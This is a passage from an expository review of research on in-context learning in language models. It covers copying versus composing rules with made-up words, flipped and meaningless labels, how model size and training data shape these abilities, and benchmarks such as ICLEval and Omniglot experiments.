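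In most tests, copying and applying the rule can give the same answer, so a correct reply doesn't show which the model did. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed prompts in which the two give different answers. They used made-up words, as the psychologist Jean Berko did in 1958 when she asked children for the plural of "wug". A shortened version of their prompt has these lines:

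| Line in the prompt | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `small dap = dap-il` | "small" adds -il |
| `big trum = trum-or` | "big" adds -or |
| `one fen = fen-um` | "one" adds -um |
| `many pab = pab-nak` | "many" adds -nak |
| `small one gib = gib-il-um` | the size ending goes before the number ending |
| `small many vok = vok-il-nak` | the same order again |
| `big one zud = zud-or-um` | the same order again |
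| `big many wug =` | (the model must complete this line) |

No line shows a word that is both big and many. Combining the definitions gives `wug-or-nak`. Copying the endings from the closest demonstration, "big one", gives `wug-or-um`. The full prompts include every kind of line twice, in random order. The words, the endings and their meanings change from prompt to prompt, so the model could not get the answer from a rule stored in its weights.

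Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to these two forms:

`P(copy) = p(copied form) / (p(copied form) + p(correct form))`

If a model gives `wug-or-um` a probability of 6% and `wug-or-nak` a probability of 2%, then P(copy) is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that the model has no preference. The two forms share the new word and the first ending, so P(copy) measures only the choice between -um and -nak, and a model that would never write either form can still have a low P(copy). Yang and colleagues therefore also checked how often the model gave the correct form the highest probability of the four possible combinations, where chance is 25%, and how often it wrote the correct form in full without being given options.

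They tested 17 models on 320 prompts each. The table shows ten of them.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form most probable of four | Wrote the correct form | Wrote the copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.75 | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 3% | 1% | 35% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
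| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 84% | 54% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |

Pythia 12B copies, while Qwen3 1.7B, a seventh of its size, prefers the composed answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that size doesn't explain the difference between copying and composing models. This is clearly right between families, but within the newer families size matters a good deal. P(copy) falls from 0.50 to 0.09 between Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B, and from 0.86 to 0.02 between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. In the Pythia family, larger models don't do noticeably better. Even when a model prefers the right form, it may not write it. In about half of its answers, Qwen3 1.7B gave only one ending and stopped.

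In a further test of 16 models, results varied widely among those with around seven billion parameters. Marin 8B gave the correct form the highest probability on 88% of prompts, Comma 7B on 87% and OLMo 3 7B on 83%. The figure was 17% for OpenLLaMA 7B v2, 9% for Lucie 7B, 8% for RedPajama 7B and 4% for BLOOM 7B. Testing only the last four would wrongly suggest that models of this size cannot combine rules from a prompt.

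### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

To see where the answers came from, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to a few tokens as it answered, without changing the prompt. A model that copies should be affected most by blocking the conflicting ending in the closest demonstration (-um in the example), while a model that composes should be affected most by blocking the word in the question that names the requested value ("many").

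Pythia 2.8B normally gave the copied form about eight times the probability of the correct one. Blocking its access to the conflicting ending reversed this, making the correct form about thirteen times as probable as the copied one. Qwen3 8B normally gave the correct form several thousand times the probability of the copied one, but blocking its access to "many" made the copied form four or five times as probable as the correct one. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect on either model. Deleting the closest demonstration from the prompt also made Pythia 2.8B give the correct form a higher probability than the copied one.

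Yang and colleagues then ran the test on saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its training. The model learned the parts of the task long before it could combine them.

| What changed in OLMo 2 7B | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Began its answer with the right new word | 11 billion |
| Gave the right ending for the first attribute alone, such as "big" | 76 billion |
| Wrote combinations that the prompt had shown | 224 billion |
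| Gave the right ending for the second attribute alone, such as "many" | 338 billion |
| The word in the question came to affect the answer more than the closest demonstration did | 336 to 630 billion |
| Favoured the missing combination more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Wrote the missing combination on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

If the figures from Olsson and colleagues' models carry over, composing took roughly 300 times as much text as forming induction heads. The table may also explain Pythia's results, since the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, and OLMo 2 7B was still copying at that point. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Amber 7B and OLMoE never stopped copying over 1.3 trillion and 5 trillion tokens, respectively.

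The order of events is fairly consistent, with exceptions. OLMo 3 7B and Comma followed it closely, but in an older OLMo 7B the question gained lasting control only after accuracy had begun to rise, and in OLMo 2 13B control switched back to the closest demonstration for a while. When Yang and colleagues replaced the made-up endings with short codes, OLMo 2 7B composed much earlier, at about 140 billion tokens, and control shifted at about the same time as accuracy rose. So the long gap in the table may be partly because word endings are difficult.

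### Suppressing copying and teaching composition

The neurons that Ali and colleagues removed seemed to prevent a model from giving the right answer. Yang and colleagues got a different result with made-up words. They continued training SmolLM2 360M, an open model from Hugging Face, while penalising ten attention heads that favoured copying for attending to the conflicting ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about a third to less than 1%, but after about a billion more tokens of training, the model still never wrote the correct form.

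Yang and colleagues replaced the output of Pythia's 16 strongest induction heads at the point of answering with those heads' output from other prompts. This made two Pythia models much better at choosing the next ending when the rest of the word was already in place. But when the models had to write the whole word, they produced the correct form on only 7% and 11% of prompts, up from 3% and 5%. They also got much worse at writing combinations that the prompt had shown. Ali and colleagues' results probably differ because their models already knew how to form a plural, whereas Pythia had no composed answer hidden behind the copied one.

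Further training created the missing ability. Yang and colleagues took a copy of SmolLM2 1.7B saved after about 2.1 trillion tokens of training and trained it on another billion, 3% of them from synthetic documents. Each document defined some endings, showed some of the combinations, then asked for others and gave the answers. The words and endings differed from those in the test. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from the synthetic documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero. By the end, the model wrote the correct form on more than 99% of prompts, compared with about 1% when the further training used only ordinary text. The model's predictions on general text barely changed.

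The same quantity of real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect. Exposure to definitions therefore wasn't enough, and what helped seems to have been practice at answering questions from them. SmolLM2 360M learned almost as well from documents in which every requested combination also appeared somewhere in the text, so it didn't need to practise producing unseen combinations.

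This is strong evidence against a minimum size for composing, at least in this form. After training on the synthetic documents, SmolLM2 360M wrote the correct form on 65% to 84% of prompts. RedPajama 7B, a copying model, went from 4% to over 90% after a small set of added weights was trained on similar documents. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task. After 50 steps, or about 1,600 training prompts, the correct form was the most probable on more than 90% of prompts. These models were large enough to learn the procedure, but their original training had not taught it to them.

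The improvement carried over to few other tests. SmolLM2 360M also got better at versions of the test that used codes or nouns from Southern Quechua, an Andean language. But on five other tests of combining rules, scores at 1.7B changed by no more than three percentage points. The added weights for larger models did no better. OLMo 2 7B lost about 20 points on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

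Training on more varied material helped a model use unfamiliar labels. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question that can only be answered using the definition. One exercise renames California as Wisconsin and asks for the new name of California. They fine-tuned SmolLM2 1.7B on 57 million tokens of exercises and compared it with a copy trained on the original documents. Both models then took a few-shot classification test with made-up symbols in place of the usual category names. The model trained on exercises was more accurate by 17.6 percentage points on types of question, 17.2 on types of encyclopedia entry and 3.7 on topics from a question-and-answer site. It was also more accurate on all three when the test kept the usual names but swapped their meanings.

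With SmolLM3 3B, the gains held on two of the three datasets. Neither set of exercises improved every test, as some reasoning scores fell by a few points and SmolLM2 kept copying on the made-up-word test, where its score didn't change. A model can therefore learn to follow new labels from a prompt without learning to combine new endings, so a single in-context learning score at 1.7B would hide a difference that depends on training.

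Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from two variants of one controlled task, while in-context learning covers many other behaviours. Their training experiments stop at eight billion parameters, and the synthetic documents have the same format as the test, which limits how far the improvement is likely to carry over. The attention heads they identified account for only part of the copying, so the stronger evidence about its source comes from blocking parts of the prompt.

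### What a copied answer shows

A model can copy an example even when it has processed the question. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value, such as "many" instead of "one". The Pythia models wrote the matching form in 59% to 69% of cases when the new combination already appeared in the prompt, but in at most 8% when it didn't. Qwen3 8B wrote the unseen combination in 91% of cases. The Pythia models had processed the request and could act on it as long as a demonstration contained the endings they needed.

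A copied demonstration is thus evidence that the model has picked up the form of the answer, and often part of the request, from the prompt. But the model has not used the prompt to build an answer that isn't already in it. This is a narrower failure than being unable to learn from examples, and training removed it in models far smaller than 7B.

In the plain version of the office task, every value in Omar Haddad's record is on the fourth line, so a model that returns a value from Mei Tan's record has copied from the wrong line. Moving a different record to the end of the list would show whether the model copies from the nearest one. The other version asks for the person's age plus the number of letters in the city's name. The correct answer, 50, isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute it. The made-up-word results suggest that suppressing its tendency to copy would not be enough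 for it to do this.

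## Which parts of learning from examples improve with size?

In the made-up-word test, larger models did better within the newer families, although size didn't determine which models copied. To find out what size helps with, researchers can give models of several sizes a prompt that their general knowledge can't answer and measure how much they learn from the demonstrations alone.

### Labels that contradict the model's training

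When a prompt shows film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" and then asks for the label of a new review, a model could ignore which label goes with which review and still score well, because it can already tell praise from complaint. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) removed this help in two separate tests. They flipped the labels in one, so that praise was labeled "negative" and complaints "positive", and replaced them with "foo" and "bar" in the other.

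The score in the flipped-label test is the share of answers that match the true labels. On a task with two labels, a model that ignores the flip keeps its usual score, one that follows it scores below 50%, and one that follows it perfectly scores 0%. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, spotting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label.

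OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3 in the InstructGPT series, showed the clearest reversal. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. The lowest score for a PaLM base model with flipped labels was 31%. Small models' scores fell only a little and often stayed above 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that overriding what a model learned in training is an emergent ability. They add that the result could have turned out otherwise, since larger models presumably have stronger expectations about what "positive" means.

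The 175B version of GPT-3 is an awkward case because its accuracy fell only to about 50%. It stopped relying on the usual meanings of the labels but did not adopt the new ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model because it behaves like the smaller GPT-3 models. Under that definition, a large model that fails the test is counted as small. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, so the biggest drop comes from a model whose size outsiders can only guess.

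Two further results weaken the link with size. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance with flipped labels, even at 540B. When the task was to say whether a sentence was subjective or objective, the scores of all the models dropped, including the small ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues have no explanation for this. Perhaps the models associate "objective" less strongly with a sentence about a film than they do "positive".

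### Labels that mean nothing

The labels "foo" and "bar" have no old meaning to override, so a model only has to learn which kind of input goes with which label. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones when these labels replaced the natural ones, and large models gained more from additional demonstrations. PaLM provides the best evidence because its three sizes share the same training data and procedure. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM 8B and 62B were near chance and PaLM 540B was well above it. For hate speech, accuracy jumped between 8B and 62B.

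Even small models do better than chance on easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews by sentiment or questions by type. Four InstructGPT models, from smallest to largest, scored 80%, 91%, 94% and 93% on film reviews with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". When the labels were flipped, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, the third model, text-curie-001, agreed with the demonstrated labels 74 percentage points less often. A model that fails the flipped-label test may therefore still learn well from its demonstrations.

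Size mattered more when the new inputs did not closely resemble the demonstrations. Jerry Wei and colleagues drew the demonstrations from one collection of film reviews and the test reviews from another. The smallest InstructGPT model's accuracy fell from 80% to 54% or 44%, depending on which collection supplied the demonstrations, while the largest model's accuracy stayed at 92% or 93%.

Instruction tuning can make up some of the difference between small and large models. When the examples had meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 8B was 9.6 points more accurate than PaLM 8B and almost as accurate as PaLM 62B.

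### Why larger models might respond more to the demonstrations

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on two simplified transformers. In the first, each demonstration is a list of numbers and an answer, their weighted sum. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. The model's size is its rank, *r*, the number of independent directions in the input that it can track. The best model of a given rank tracks the directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the others.

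If the model trained on long prompts, its expected error on a new prompt with *M* demonstrations is approximately

`error ≈ missed + [(r + 1) × covered + r × missed + r × noise] / M`

Here "covered" is the part of the answer's variance that comes from directions the model tracks, "missed" is the part from directions it ignores, and "noise" is the variance of random errors in the demonstrated answers. A larger *r* reduces the missed part but increases the error due to noise. Suppose the answer depends on only two directions, and models of rank 2 and rank 10 both track them, so "missed" is 0. If "covered" and "noise" are both 1, the error with 100 demonstrations is about 0.05 for the rank-2 model and 0.21 for the rank-10 model. The larger model does worse because it also fits irrelevant details.

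The second transformer classifies inputs by whether two hidden features agree, and its size is its number of attention heads. The heads of the best small network are a subset of the heads of the best large one. The extra heads again cover less important features and let in more noise.

Shi and colleagues treat flipped labels as noise, which would explain why larger models react to them more strongly. This explanation works well when a prompt contains a few wrong labels, but less well when every label is flipped, because the labels then contain no random error and consistently follow the reverse of the usual rule. The theory does not explain why a larger model would learn the reversed rule.

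Shi and colleagues also ran the flipped-label test on Llama models of up to 70B and saw the same pattern as Jerry Wei and colleagues. They then added an irrelevant sentence to each input and measured attention in the last layer. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the original sentence, while Llama 2 70B attended to both. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only two models and one layer.

If larger models take in more irrelevant detail, they could do worse than small ones when a prompt has very few demonstrations. *Understanding How Model Size Affects Few-shot Instruction Prompting* (San Joaquin and Haroen, 2022) reports one such case. Each prompt marked an adjective in a sentence and asked which of two versions of the sentence replaced it with its opposite. With one or two demonstrations, the largest of four InstructGPT models was the least accurate. The trend was weaker with ten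 demonstrations, and with none, accuracy was about the same at every size.

San Joaquin and Haroen suggest that the right answer often sounds unnatural, as in "a untroubled household", and that larger models more strongly prefer familiar wording. A simpler possibility is that models that give demonstrations more weight follow the wrong rule, since a single demonstration whose answer is "B" fits both the intended rule and the rule "always answer B". The test had only 300 questions with two options each, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

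### Flipped labels in newer small models

Flipped labels do make newer 8B models less accurate. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1B to 12B. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the labels were right and 47.4% when they were flipped. A single flipped demonstration lowered its sentiment accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, so the effect grew with the number of demonstrations. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 52.8%.

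Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn new meanings for labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the flip perfectly. The accuracies are more informative. On film reviews, 52.6% of the answers matched the flipped label, so the model had largely stopped relying on the old meanings but had not learned the reversed rule. The prompts had at most eight demonstrations, compared with 32 in Jerry Wei and colleagues' two-label tasks, and longer prompts might have brought the model closer to learning it.

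Even smaller models have learned flipped labels on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with other architectures, including Zamba2 1.2B and Mamba2 1.3B, and scored answers against the flipped labels. On tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt, all the models learned the flipped labels as they were given more demonstrations. Attention-based models improved the most.

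Research on the internal mechanism also suggests a gradual change. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three base models of three to four billion parameters label sentences with invented words. By the middle layers, each label in the prompt carries information about the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, attention heads in later layers compare its class with these stored classes and copy the matching label. These heads resemble induction heads, but they match the class of a sentence instead of a particular token.

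Gao and Gao found the same parts in models from 0.6B to 8B within one family. Across that range, larger models prefer the flipped labels more strongly, and a group of attention heads that suppress the labels' ordinary meaning has a larger effect. If this holds more widely, small models have a weaker form of the ability that Jerry Wei and colleagues found only in large ones. The evidence covers only two-label classification with up to twelve demonstrations, a small part of what people use prompts for.

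### Recognising a task and learning a new one

The earlier office example separated task recognition from task learning. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured each by comparing three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. They used GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

| Demonstrations | What the model can use |
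|---|---|
| Natural labels, correctly assigned | Both its existing knowledge and the pairs |
| Natural labels, assigned at random | Only its existing knowledge of the task (recognition) |
| Abstract labels such as 0 and 1, consistently assigned | Only the pairs (learning) |

With random labels, the match between reviews and labels is uninformative, but the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" still show what the task is. With abstract labels, Pan and colleagues removed all wording that described the task. They also drew a new assignment of labels for every test item, because even "0" and "1" have associations (models tend to link "0" with negative).

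Accuracy with random labels was roughly the same at every model size and with any number of demonstrations. Even the smallest models recognised tasks to some extent. With eight demonstrations, the 350M GPT-3 model was about 10 points above guessing and the 350M OPT model about 5. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with size. More demonstrations made little difference to small models, while large ones kept improving. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 175B and OPT 66B did as well with abstract labels as with natural ones. LLaMA 65B improved too but did not catch up. Pan and colleagues conclude that small models can recognise tasks but can't learn them.

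Jerry Wei and colleagues classed GPT-3 175B as small because of its flipped-label results. On many tasks it also lost more accuracy with "foo" and "bar" than the smaller GPT-3 models did. The two papers used different labels, prompts and datasets, and evidently those differences made the same model look capable in one paper and incapable in the other. A size threshold from either paper therefore applies only to the test used in that paper.

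Abstract labels also may not test whether a model can learn a new task. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might connect the examples to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. A model that learns to write "0" after complaints has learned a new name for a category it already knew, while the harder version of the office task requires a new operation. Pan and colleagues found that abstract-label scores rose faster with size on sentiment than on judging whether one sentence follows from another, so difficulty matters even among these tasks.

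Models do seem to handle task recognition and task learning separately. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified different attention heads for the two. Removing the recognition heads left a model unable to settle on one of the task's labels, while removing the learning heads mainly made it choose the wrong label.

### Copying and rule learning in open models

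*ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses tests that need little knowledge of language or facts, so that a low score would more likely reflect poor use of the prompt. It divides in-context learning into exact copying and rule learning.

There are two copying tasks. The running-text task replaces a name in a Wikipedia paragraph with a random string such as `521351caba13f591`. The prompt ends with the first half of the string, and the model has to supply the second half. In the structured-text task, the prompt lists keys with their values, then repeats one key, and the model has to give its value.

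Each rule task gives the model several demonstrations and a new input. Format tasks include converting a record between notations, such as from a Markdown table to XML. Order tasks include rearranging words in a fixed new order. Statistics tasks include counting, removing duplicates and listing a person's friends from a set of statements. List-mapping tasks apply a hidden rule to a list of numbers. In one, the first number is how many of the following numbers to keep, so `[2, 7, 66, 6, 93, 4, 47]` becomes `[7, 66]`. For nearly all tasks, only an exact match counts as correct.

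The table gives scores out of 1 for some of the models, with the amount of text in their training.

| Model | Training tokens | Copying, running text | Copying, structured text | Format rules | Order rules | Statistics rules | List mapping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 3 trillion | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
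| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | not published | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
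| Llama 3 70B | not listed | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Accuracy at copying from running text shows no trend with model size. TinyLlama and Llama 2 70B both score 0.89, and both Llama 3 models score lower. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer may split half a string differently from the same characters in the whole string. In the example above, Llama 2 reads the prompt's last two letters, "ca", as one token, but in the full string "c" is its own token and "a" is part of the next one. The token sequence at the end of the prompt therefore never appeared earlier in that form. Several models, up to LLaMA 65B, answered `13f591` instead of `ba13f591`.

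Of these tests, looking up a value in a list is the most similar to finding the right line for Omar Haddad, and its scores don't follow model size either. LLaMA 7B scored 0.33 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.87, twice the score of Llama 2 70B. Models made more mistakes when many keys looked alike, either giving another key's value or producing a string that wasn't in the list.

Rule learning improves with size, particularly on the hard rules. The best score on the statistics task was 0.25 among models of about 1B, 0.63 among models of about 10B and 0.87 among models above 30B. Scores varied most on the task of listing someone's friends, where TinyLlama got 0.01, LLaMA 7B 0.03, Llama 3 8B 0.56 and Llama 3 70B 0.97. On format conversion, the task most like turning the office list into JSON, TinyLlama got 0.59, LLaMA 7B 0.78, Mistral 7B 0.84 and Llama 3 70B 0.87, so there was little improvement above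 7B.

Large models also failed in ways that small ones did not. In one format task, the model had to name the notation of a record, choosing from six names that appeared in the demonstrations. LLaMA 65B got none right, while TinyLlama got 38%. Most models tended to answer "JSON", but the listed name was "JSONL". More demonstrations fixed this in the models that Chen and colleagues retested. On one version of the task, Llama 2 7B rose from 2% correct with six demonstrations to 98% with twelve.

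Chen and colleagues suggest that statistics tasks are hard for small models because the answer depends on many places in the prompt at once. In one task, the model counts how often words such as "up" and "down" occur. Llama 2 7B was right 47% of the time with two different words to count and 7% with four. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell less, from 77% to 43%.

Checkpoints saved during training support the same conclusion. TinyLlama 1.1B and Baichuan2 7B gained most of their skill on these tests in roughly the first 200 billion tokens, and TinyLlama's ability to copy from running text peaked before 10 billion. Most scores then rose slowly or not at all, even though Baichuan2's factual knowledge continued to grow. Statistics rules were an exception. Baichuan2 kept improving on them, while TinyLlama improved only slightly despite training on more text. This is some of the better evidence for a real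 limit on small models, though the two models also differ in data and design.

### Comparing sizes with the training held fixed

Llama 3 8B beats LLaMA 65B on average, but it trained on more than ten times as much text, with a different tokenizer. Llama 2 allows a fairer test of size, because its 7B, 13B and 70B versions all trained on two trillion tokens. They average 0.56, 0.59 and 0.69 on Chen and colleagues' tests, so a tenfold increase in size added 13 points. Going from LLaMA 7B to Llama 3 8B, which is nearly the same size, added 20 points. Within Llama 2, scores rose with size on order rules (0.63 to 0.87) and statistics rules (0.32 to 0.59), but not on structured copying (0.45 to 0.43).

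The PaLM models, which also share their training, differed greatly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on a test with numbers. In that test, Jerry Wei and colleagues made each demonstration a list of random whole numbers, labelled by whether a hidden weighted sum of them passed a hidden threshold. All three PaLM models could do this for lists of up to eight numbers, and 540B was no better than 8B. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in code, managed lists of 64 numbers, while the smaller ones were near chance at 16. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that the largest Codex model differed from the others in something besides size, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about it to show what.

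*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes with matched training, using the Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed a repeated sequence of random tokens, which can't have occurred in the training text. With sequences of five tokens, accuracy was 7% at 70M, 45% at 160M and 96% at 410M, and it stayed above 90% at larger sizes. This is the closest thing to a size threshold in these experiments, and a 7B model is about 17 times larger than this task requires.

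Other tasks had no such step. In one, each demonstration was a list of four random words followed by the word in a certain position, and the model had to pick the word in the same position from a new list. When the answer was the second word, accuracy was 13% at 410M, 24% at 6.9B and 22% at 12B, so even the 12B model had barely learned the rule. It did much better when the answer was always the first word (78%) or the last (90%). Llama 3.1 8B got 40% on the second word, so training helped where adding parameters to Pythia models no longer did.

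Larger models were steadily better at translating single words after a few demonstrations, and Niu and colleagues could fit a smooth curve to the improvement. Translation also improved steadily during training, whereas copying appeared suddenly, between steps 512 and 1,000 of 143,000. That jump remained when Niu and colleagues scored the probability of the right token instead of counting exact answers, so the scoring method didn't cause it. The abrupt change was therefore in copying, the simplest skill, although an argument from emergence would lead one to expect that translation, the more complex skill, would be hard to predict.

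Some limitations did not improve with size. Every Pythia model from 410M parameters up copied common words more reliably than rare tokens, and this gap was similar at all sizes and lasted until the end of training. Performance on a task that required models to reason as if two countries had swapped capitals rose and fell during training with no clear pattern.

Niu and colleagues also cite Sheng Lu and others, who in 2024 reported a strong correlation between a model's few-shot performance and its success on new tasks after instruction tuning. If the correlation holds, few-shot tests of base models would help predict how well chat models of the same size will do, and a general improvement in in-context learning could look like a series of separate new abilities.

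In controlled comparisons, recognising a familiar task does not improve with size above 350M parameters, and literal copying stops improving at a few hundred million, so neither can explain a failure at 7B. Using unfamiliar labels, overriding familiar ones and applying rules that draw on many parts of the prompt all tend to improve with size, and the evidence that small models are at a real disadvantage is strongest for the last of these. No experiment locates a common threshold for these skills. PaLM's performance jumped between 8B and 62B on one task and between 62B and 540B on another.

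It is hard to isolate what size contributes beyond that, because the newer models that do well at 7B or 8B differ from earlier ones in several ways. Llama 3 8B was trained on at least 15 times as many tokens as LLaMA 7B, drawn from a different mixture of text, and it outscored a model from the earlier generation that was eight times its size.

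## How much depends on what the model was trained on?

Comparing Llama 3 8B with LLaMA 7B can't show which change in training made the newer model better. A cleaner method is to design the training data and change one property at a time while keeping the model size fixed. Researchers first did this with models small enough to train many times.

### Which properties of text teach a model to look back

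Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used pictures instead of words. Their data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store every character's label in its weights. It could also look for the same character earlier in the sequence and copy the label from there.

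Four changes to the training data made a 12-layer transformer better at using labelled examples in its input. One test showed the model two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so a model that ignored the examples would be right half the time. In another test, the ninth character did not appear among the first eight, so the model could only rely on a label it had learned in training.

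| Property | In the experiment | In ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | More sequences in which the ninth character had already appeared three times | A surname that is rare overall occurs ten times in one article |
| Many rare items | 1,600 characters instead of 100 | Most words in a dictionary are rare |
| Several meanings | A character had several possible labels but kept one within a sequence | "Bank" means one thing in a finance report and another in a fishing guide |
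| Variation | Drawings by 20 people instead of one identical image | Writers express the same idea in different words |

Burstiness and a large number of characters were both necessary for in-context learning. This is probably because a model has few chances to memorise a rare character, but if that character tends to occur several times in a sequence, looking back at its earlier occurrences nearly always works. Most of these changes to the training data also made the model worse at memorising labels.

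A useful language model must know facts from training, such as that Paris is in France, and also pick up a name that occurs only in the current prompt. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some training characters much more common than others. They followed Zipf's law, in which the probability of the item ranked *x* is proportional to `1/x^α`. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. At that value the model memorised the ten most common characters and still learned unfamiliar ones from the sequence. With no skew it relied only on the sequence, and with a strong skew it could no longer learn from the sequence. Word frequencies in natural languages follow Zipf's law with α close to 1.

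The right data was not enough. Recurrent networks, an older design, never did better than chance on new characters, even when they matched the transformer in depth and number of parameters. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the same properties of the data enabled learning in a simplified, three-parameter model of how induction heads form. Without those properties, in-context learning comes much later in training or not at all.

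In the Omniglot test, the right label always appears in the sequence, as the values do in the plain version of the office task. The model has to find and copy it, which is easier than applying a new rule.

### Memorised rules and general ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used arithmetic to study new rules. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 inputs, each a list of eight numbers, with their outputs. Each output was the weighted sum of the input's numbers plus random noise. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training, then tested the model on weights not used in training.

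A model can remember the training tasks and work out which of them the demonstrations most resemble. Or it can calculate the weights from the demonstrations, which statisticians do with a method called ridge regression. Take a version with one weight, and suppose that training included only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 2". The prompt shows that 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 10, and asks about 3. A model that recalls tasks chooses "multiply by 2", the closer match, and answers 6. Ridge regression estimates the weight as

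`(1 × 5 + 2 × 10) / (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0.25) = 4.76`

and answers 14.3, close to the correct 15. The 0.25 is the variance of the noise and makes the estimate slightly cautious. These two strategies correspond closely to task recognition and task learning.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model relied on recall. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, the best possible method here, and somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks it began to solve new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. Above that threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model better at new tasks, but below it, the extra sequences improved recall and made the model worse at new tasks.

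Larger models generally needed more variety in their training tasks. A model with half the layers and half the width of the eight-layer main model crossed its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this smaller model deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the main model had no effect. Presumably a model with more capacity can memorise more tasks before it learns a general method. The threshold also rose with the difficulty of the rule, to roughly 33,000 tasks for 16 weights and 66,000 for 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of possible rules, which increases exponentially with the number of weights.

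Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in web text, so these thresholds can't be converted into a requirement for a 7B model. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on trillions of tokens that repeat the same few problems might recall those problems better and learn new ones less well.

### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued the Omniglot experiment for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. The model's ability to learn new characters from the sequence rose to a peak and then slowly disappeared, while its error on the training data kept falling. The model came to rely on memorized labels, although it could have found the answer in every training sequence. When the researchers replaced the drawings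 with LLaMA's internal representations of tokens, the ability faded even sooner.

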